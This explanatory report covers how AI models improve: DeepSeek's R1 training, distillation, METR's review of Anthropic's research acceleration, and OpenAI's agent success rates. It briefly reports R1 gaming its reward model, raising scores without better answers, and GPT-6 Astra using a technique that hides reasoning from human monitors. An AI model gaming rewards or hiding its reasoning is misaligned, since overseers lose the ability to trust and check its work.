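DeepSeek's reasoning models give a much cleaner comparison. In December 2024, the company released DeepSeek-V3, which rests on a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to that base model and called the result R1-Zero. They gave it no human-written solutions to imitate. A program checked whether each final answer was right and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format.

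For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training procedure compared the reward *r* of each answer with the rewards of the whole group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

It then made answers with a positive *A* more probable and those with a negative *A* less probable. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so *A* is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 answers are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

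The method therefore works only if the base model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a 15.6% chance of being correct, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will succeed. If each has a 1% chance, that falls to 15%. A better base model lets reinforcement learning work on harder questions, which may be one reason Ge and colleagues' formula multiplies the two contributions.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, during which the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Taking the most common of several answers raised its accuracy to 86.7%. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers and more often checked its work and tried other approaches. Both accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the improvement came from letting the model reason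 for longer.

The gain of 62 points is large, but the starting point was low because a base model has not learned to answer questions. DeepSeek-V3, the assistant that DeepSeek built on the same base model, scored 39.2%, but it is not a pure baseline because DeepSeek had trained it partly on outputs from an early R1 model. The base model's training data came from web pages and e-books, and some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model may have absorbed knowledge from those models indirectly.

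R1-Zero had practical faults, such as mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. To build R1, the researchers started again from the base model and added further training stages. The table shows scores, mostly percentages, after each stage.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Editing code (Aider-Polyglot) | Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
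| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 12.2 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 6.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Added reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Added examples of reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Added reinforcement learning on reasoning and preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 53.3 | 87.6 |

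The readable examples initially lowered the AIME score by 19 points, and it took two more stages to recover them. The final R1 was only 1.9 points ahead of R1-Zero on the AIME and 4.3 points behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But it was far better at following instructions, editing code and giving answers that judges preferred. As with GPT-4's training from human feedback, how large the improvement looks depends on whether the test covers hard problems or everyday usefulness.

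The measured benefit of R1's extra training stages also depends on which edition of the results the reader uses. In the January 2025 figures, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats, R1-Zero scored 71.0% on the AIME and R1 scored 79.8%, so the extra stages seemed to add 8.8 points. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek said it used the readable examples to improve performance as well as readability. The revised scores show little of that performance advantage in competition mathematics.

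### Distillation compared with direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested two ways of giving a small model the same skill. It first repeated the R1-Zero method on Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available base model from Alibaba that has 32 billion parameters. It then tried distillation, training the same base model on answers from R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples prepared with R1 and distilled several other small models in the same way.

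The 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME when trained directly with reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when trained by distillation instead. The distilled model came within about seven points of R1, which has 21 times as many parameters.

One likely reason is that a small base model rarely finds a correct solution to a hard problem, so reinforcement learning has little to strengthen. A distilled model can learn from complete solutions that it would never have found itself. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that distillation with even a small number of examples can beat reinforcement learning on the same base model. The distilled model tried more approaches to a problem and commented more on its own reasoning.

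Direct reinforcement learning can work better on small models than the 26-point gap implies. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists a model from Xiaomi with only seven billion parameters that reached 56.4% this way. Xiaomi used its own base model, so this was not a repeat of DeepSeek's experiment, but it suggests that the base model limited DeepSeek's result. Developers can also combine the two methods. Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview started from DeepSeek's distilled model, added reinforcement learning, and reached 79.7%.

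Some reported gains from this combination were not reproduced when the models were retested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-evaluated several models that outside groups had built from DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. One group had claimed improvements of 10 to 15%, but the re-evaluation found no statistically significant gain. Two other models improved on the 2024 AIME without a comparable gain on the 2025 one, a sign of overfitting to the older test. Only DeepScaleR was clearly better on all the benchmarks. Each year's AIME has just 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, and lucky runs can easily be mistaken for the effect of a better method.

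Distillation lets a laboratory pass most of a flagship model's new skill to its cheaper models almost immediately. DeepSeek, for example, released its distilled models together with R1. The low cost of those models doesn't include the cost of training R1 itself, though.

### Base models, data and training environments

DeepMind started AlphaZero's network from random settings for each game. Developers of language models can rarely afford to do that for every release, so they reuse the base model. DeepSeek estimated that renting chips cost about $294,000 for R1-Zero and R1, compared with about $5.3 million for pretraining the base model. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments. A company could run the later stages about 18 times for the price of one pretraining run, which helps to explain how new versions can come out within months of each other. OpenAI's plans for GPT-6.1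 Astra also involved reusing a base model, but the company shelved Astra in September 2026, before its public release.

Developers also transfer what one model has learned to the next by having it write and judge training data. In rejection sampling, which DeepSeek used before R1's final stage, a model writes many answers and the developer keeps only the good ones as training examples. For tasks without a checkable answer, Guo and colleagues had V3 compare pairs of responses. V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order because models tend to favour a response based on its position. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference and used them to train a reward model for R1.

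An older model's judgement is of limited use in training a newer one. When the researchers trained R1 for too long on the reward model's scores, it learned to raise its score without improving its answers. They therefore used these scores in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. A program that checks a mathematical result is much harder to exploit, so methods that depend on reliable scoring have been easier to apply to mathematics than to writing.

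A training environment packages tasks, tools and a scoring program so that a model can practise. Unlike a network's settings, an environment can be used with any later model, whatever its size or design. But its tasks become less useful as models improve, much as benchmarks saturate. If a model solves a task 98% of the time, all 16 of its attempts will succeed 72% of the time, and under DeepSeek's method the model then learns nothing from them. Each generation therefore needs harder environments.

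The supply of reinforcement learning environments influences which skills improve. Software engineering tasks took so long to score that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 was not much better than V3 at them. R1 also could not use a search engine or a calculator. Guo and colleagues expected to fix this in the next version because suitable environments would not be hard to build. In 2026, however, AI agents succeeded at only 29% of assignments to build environments at OpenAI.

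### Who came up with the ideas

AI systems can contribute more directly to their successors by helping design them. OpenAI describes this work as a chain of steps in which researchers think of an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, find the faults and add the successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. OpenAI's coding agents write much of the software, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output between January and August 2026.

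OpenAI also used earlier models to oversee the training of GPT-6 Astra, according to Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research there (24tv.ua, *OpenAI випустила GPT-6 Astra*). But whether AI progress could become self-reinforcing depends more on models inventing training methods than on their overseeing training runs.

In November 2026, OpenAI published its staff's accounts of where the main ideas in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises them. Post-training and safety researchers said people had come up with all the main ideas, although models had helped to carry them out. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some of the ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

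These recollections come from people with a stake in the answer, and a researcher who develops an idea in conversation with an agent may find it hard to say later whose idea it was. But the recollections fit other evidence from the company. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. Pachocki attributed the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss mostly to long-term investments and less to automation.

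The exception in pretraining still matters because better base models benefit everything built on them. One pretraining researcher claimed to be better than the agents at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first public model that OpenAI has rated "high" risk for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). That rating concerns what the model could contribute to its successors, whereas the staff were describing how OpenAI had made it.

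### When several changes arrive at once

A record of techniques can show that a developer used a method, but often not how much it helped. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work on a computer, compared with 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two were only 1.4 points apart on GPQA Diamond. Targeted training on long tasks could explain this pattern, but so could a better base model that had little room left to improve on GPQA.

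OpenAI also updated the Codex harness, the software around the model, when it launched Astra. It reported that the new model and updated harness together were 1.9 times as fast on a set of web-browsing tasks. It also introduced an experimental way for Astra to keep notes when a conversation became too long for the model's memory. Customers who found the new system better at long projects could not tell how much of the improvement came from the notes.

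Laboratories also choose what to disclose. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* puts the number of processors used for Astra at 100,000, but the amount of computation can't be calculated without the length of the run. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* cites a report in The Information that Astra uses a new technique that hides some or all of its reasoning from human readers. OpenAI's launch report acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, but attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether a new technique contributed to Astra's scores.

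OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its prices by 20% for most tokens and 60% for cached input, which is text the system has already processed. These cuts alone could not have brought the cost below 40% of its earlier level, so the model must also have used fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them. A better base model, different reinforcement learning or training on shorter answers could each have had that effect.

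A developer could measure how much each change contributed to a model by retraining it several times, leaving out one change each time. For a flagship model, each run could cost about as much as the original. Laboratories usually make these comparisons on small models, which understates the value of methods whose benefits grow with scale.

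## An outside review of one lab's unreleased models

Outsiders rarely see a lab's newest models before release, or the internal records that would explain why those models are better. In autumn 2026, Anthropic showed METR some of these records, including test scores for three unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

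thezvi quotes its main conclusion. In October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. It also thought that most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, a separate claim that rests on weaker evidence.

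### What METR saw

The review lasted about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR received benchmark scores with sample tasks, records of training compute, and data on how efficiency had changed in pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also saw staff numbers and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

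*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so their scores come from Anthropic's own testing. Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, carried out some of the analysis and commented on the work, but METR decided on the methods and conclusions itself. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

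Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still disclose its overall conclusions and where they depended on redacted material. Readers can examine the benchmark estimate in some detail but have to take much of the rest on trust. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

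### The benchmark estimate

The estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers the company's unreleased models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two weaknesses. Few models and tests appear in both the internal and the public data, so the link between the two scales is loose. Most of the available benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. The same problem probably affects the stronger models that followed it.

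METR found that Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's equivalent statement that Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year matched its progress from October 2023 to October 2025.

Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, so the real uncertainty is larger.

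### A single jump or a faster trend

A straight line fitted to a year of scores can become steeper because progress has sped up or because one model was unusually good. Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, may have been such a model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that its score was the equivalent of about 2.9 time-horizon doublings ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

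Suppose a laboratory normally gains 12 points a year but gains 12 in the six months after October 2025. Its pace might have doubled, or it might have gained its usual six points plus a single jump of six. Those results fit both explanations equally well, but models from the next six months would make it possible to tell them apart. By then, the laboratory would be 24 points up if its pace had doubled but only 18 if it had made a single jump.

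Data from the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the three unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible. METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, so that it could put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

New models had already changed Anthropic's estimates. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks) put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in September, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher, according to METR, because it includes newer, unreleased models. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the width of the interval, so the extra models mainly weakened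 the case for a single jump.

### How the assumptions change the estimate

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give quite different results. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports factors from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and a factor of 1.4 when the data include models from other laboratories.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
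|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| METR's analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment from all its evidence | about 2 |

The widest range comes from assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks in a benchmark. These assumptions determine how much extra ability a higher score represents, and so how far apart the models are on the scale. Most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues had found the same problem with the public index, where two curves fit the scores equally well.

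The estimated acceleration depends on whether a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Suppose the factor is 1.9 if it does. If each point gained after October 2025 represents only 58% as much ability as an earlier point, the factor falls to 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. If each later point represents 53% more ability, the factor rises to 2.9. Benchmark scores alone can't establish which is closer to the truth.

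METR's overall judgment of about 2 therefore also depends on other evidence, much of it redacted. Most but not all of the staff who worked on the review accepted that figure.

The choice of tasks also limits how far the estimate applies to other kinds of work. Most tasks in the AECI have results that a program or a language model can grade. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use on such tasks, so progress on them may have accelerated more than progress on others. But METR found signs that growth in the AECI had at times understated growth in real-world impact.

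### A slow baseline and catching up

An acceleration factor also rises if the earlier period was unusually slow. METR lists several reasons why it might be overestimating the acceleration, including that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been abnormally low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published by uncutnews.ch, reproduces the list in German.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in March 2024, narrowly ahead of every other model. By the end of September 2025, Anthropic's best model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 146.9, but OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150. By 11 November 2026, Anthropic was ahead again, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The table compares growth in points a year before and after the end of September 2025.

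| Models compared | Before | After | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best public model | 13.0 | 24.3 | 1.87 |
| Best public model from any company | 14.9 | 21.5 | 1.44 |

These factors are close to METR's 1.9 and 1.4. The match is partly luck, because the calculation uses only the first and last scores of each period and METR used a different index with more models. But it suggests a reason for the lower figure. Anthropic was 3.1 points behind the leader in September 2025, which lowers its growth before the break and raises it afterwards.

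Catching up is usually easier than leading, which could explain how Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, but not how it then moved eight points ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

The public figures depend heavily on Fable 5.2, because the public index showed no second acceleration up to the summer of 2026. If the model's true score were three points lower, the factors would be about 1.7 for Anthropic and 1.3 for the best model from any company.

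The factor of 1.9 describes how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, while the 1.4 is a better guide to whether the industry as a whole has sped up. Other laboratories also use AI in their research, so the 1.4 doesn't measure what would have happened without AI assistance.

### Why training compute does not explain it

Anthropic has used more and more computing power to train its models, but that alone would not make progress accelerate. In the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so compute that grows fivefold every year adds the same number of points every year. For compute to accelerate progress, it has to grow by a larger factor each year.

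The paper's average estimates are 0.27 units a year from fivefold annual growth in compute and about 0.30 from better methods, for a total of 0.57. Doubling that total through compute alone would require compute to add about 0.84 units a year. With the paper's *k* of 0.168, compute would have to grow by a factor of *e*^(0.84/0.168), or almost 150, every year, rather than 5. These are industry estimates, not Anthropic's own figures, but a change that large would be obvious to anyone with access to the company's records.

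METR had that access and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is its firmest conclusion about causes, but it does not cover the compute researchers use for experiments, which is a separate input.

The same formula shows why METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely. For that to happen while compute keeps growing fivefold a year, better methods would have to contribute 0.87 units a year instead of 0.30, almost three times as much. METR expected this to require a remarkable increase in other research inputs, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

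### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The remaining explanations include more staff, better data, an important discovery and AI assistance. METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This is a subjective estimate with wide uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

If METR's estimates are right and the overall acceleration is exactly twofold, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without it. AI therefore makes progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2), which is not quite double.

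The published evidence for AI's share of the speed-up comes mainly from staff. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's employees did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR treated informal staff polls about personal productivity as very loose evidence.

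Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is stronger against a single discovery than against hiring, because a research team that doubles in size keeps its extra staff and may produce improvements faster for years. METR saw staff numbers, so it may have had good reasons to attribute only a small share of the acceleration to hiring, but outsiders can't check those reasons.

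METR also believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since then. This agrees with Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview's high score, which credited advances by human researchers. But it is hard to reconcile with a single constant growth rate since October 2025. If AI's contribution grew a lot while the overall rate stayed the same, the contribution from other causes must have shrunk by about as much. Otherwise, the rate must have risen during the year, and the average would understate the current pace. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased again recently.

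Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. In a separate analysis based on this increase, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

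Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double the pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour *L* and experiment compute *E*, so that its rate is proportional to √(*LE*). Doubling *L* alone would then make progress only √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. AI would have to quadruple research labour to double the pace.

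### Possible bottlenecks

METR looked for limits that could slow Anthropic down within twelve months and found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. METR was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the limits changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although there were early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. If AI takes over more of the work, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in the review and did not see the redacted evidence.

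Compounding greatly increases the number of generations a company can develop in a year. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, any number of generations fits into a year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never exceeds 12 months. If the pace instead doubles once and then stays constant, the company completes four three-month generations in a year.

METR's benchmark estimate compares only two rates, one before October 2025 and one after, so it can show that the pace has changed once but not that it will keep changing. Evidence for compounding would require either a rate that continues to rise over several more generations or direct measurements of how much each new model speeds up research.

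### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Whether the factor is slightly above or below 2 matters in practice for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published commitments on managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI and not to compute or other inputs. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

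In August 2026, Anthropic said in a risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

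METR examined these claims separately in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." In May, METR (2026) had also found that the previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

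The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true acceleration is above or below 2. Treating the published interval as a rough probability distribution around 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that it is above 2, and this doesn't include the added uncertainty from the choice of models and assumptions.

The policy also uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic's best score rose at 14.2 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Compared with that rate, the 24.3 points a year since September 2025 would be an acceleration by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.9. Eleven months may be too short to count as sustained, but a faster baseline could keep the company below its threshold.

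In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic has already met it. Her interpretation is reasonable if METR's overall judgment is right, since the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. The benchmark estimate alone is not enough to support her interpretation.

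Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other laboratories how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to the threshold.

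McCandlish's argument is a good reason to withhold technical methods but a weaker reason to withhold aggregate figures. For example, a yearly index of staff numbers or experiment compute would help outsiders judge how much of the acceleration came from inputs other than AI, while revealing little about how to train a better model.

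## Success on real research work, and what staff report

METR's conclusion that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before applies only to well-specified tasks, and everyday research is less clearly specified. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that goals can change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good. In 2026, OpenAI began publishing how often its agents succeed at work its own researchers give them.

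### How OpenAI scores real assignments

Benchmark tasks stay the same from one model to the next, and a program usually checks the answers, whereas real assignments change from week to week. Researchers decide what to delegate and how to phrase it, nobody does the same task by hand for comparison, and there is rarely a prepared answer to check against.

OpenAI says in its September report that it used an AI agent, which it calls an "agentic classifier", to judge whether coding agents succeeded at what researchers asked for. The company grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and its chart of monthly success rates omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

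Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the result considerably. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 30 of 100 tasks and clearly fail at 35, while the outcomes of the other 35 are uncertain. The reported success rate is 30/65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

Human help also complicates the figures. In the six months before the September report, researchers had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. OpenAI's November report gives success rates for agents working without intervention and, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), uses an updated method. The two series therefore should not be treated as one trend.

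| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Growth in odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the two months' tasks are comparable, the length of task agents could handle at that level of success more than doubled in seven months.

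The rates vary widely by kind of work. The table covers 1 August to 18 October. Its figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
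| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents seem to do best at noticing or explaining things and worst at building things that other people's work depends on.

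OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of the tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. These claims are compatible because the definition allows human help and sets no minimum success rate, but the announcement alone could easily lead readers to overestimate what the system can do.

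### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the models. A change in the mix of tasks could have a large effect. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the tasks to half, overall success rises from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

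There is some evidence of such a shift. Between January and August, agents' output grew notably for monitoring runs and giving technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But OpenAI also found that researchers were increasingly giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. If people respond to better agents by giving them harder problems, the success rate understates the improvement. These two effects work in opposite directions, and it is unclear which is larger.

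OpenAI could remove part of the distortion by calculating success separately for each kind of work and combining the results with the same weights every month. In the example, weights fixed at one tenth monitoring and nine tenths coding would give 30% both times. But fixed weights would not correct for assignments getting harder or easier within one kind of work. To correct for that, the company would have to save some old assignments and give them to each new model, which would turn them into a benchmark.

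The classifier can also miss errors, which would make the published success rates too high. TechRadar reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. The trend in those rates is reliable only if the classifier misses such errors about equally often over time, but newer models may make errors that are harder to spot.

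### Google's and Anthropic's measures

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates from it that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools. The difference doesn't establish that OpenAI's agents are better, because the two companies' researchers assign different work.

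Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) reports that the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The article also gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair, and then asks an engineer whether to put it into use.

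The index covers Anthropic's research and development as a whole, while OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks people chose to delegate. A company that delegated a few easy tasks could score near 100% on OpenAI's measure and near zero on Anthropic's. The index also gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, so leading one eight-hour task counts as much as leading eight one-hour tasks.

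Because the index counts tasks that cross a threshold, it can rise much faster than the agents' contribution. If every task had ten equal parts, and Claude did four of them in February and six in August, its share of the work would rise from 40% to 60%, but the share of tasks it leads would rise from zero to 100%. The rise from under 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much. Anthropic also relies partly on Claude to produce the ratings. A newer Claude could rate work as Claude-led that an older one would not, and people would need to rate a sample themselves to check for this.

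### Comparing real work with benchmark horizons

Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. On METR's chart, the time horizon at 80% success had reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Forecasters who use ECI scores to extend the chart to newer models get longer horizons. Their estimates are about nine hours, which is 33 times the 16 minutes at OpenAI, and about six hours, which is 41 times the nine minutes at Google. Naam says the forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

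He thinks this is because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark, so they choose cleaner tasks than people meet at work. This agrees with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. The comparison is also hard to dismiss as irrelevant, because AI research is the work that forecasters expect AI to speed up.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would only delay the forecast progress by about 20 months, assuming horizons doubled every four months. Naam's conclusion about the future therefore depends on his second claim, that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

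Part of the gap in level arises because METR times people who are new to each task. An expert in the field, such as an OpenAI researcher working on familiar code, might finish up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this but replies that his gaps are larger than tenfold. Dividing them by ten would leave gaps of 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, each less than a year of progress at four months per doubling. The remaining gaps are probably larger than that, because ten is the upper end of the estimate.

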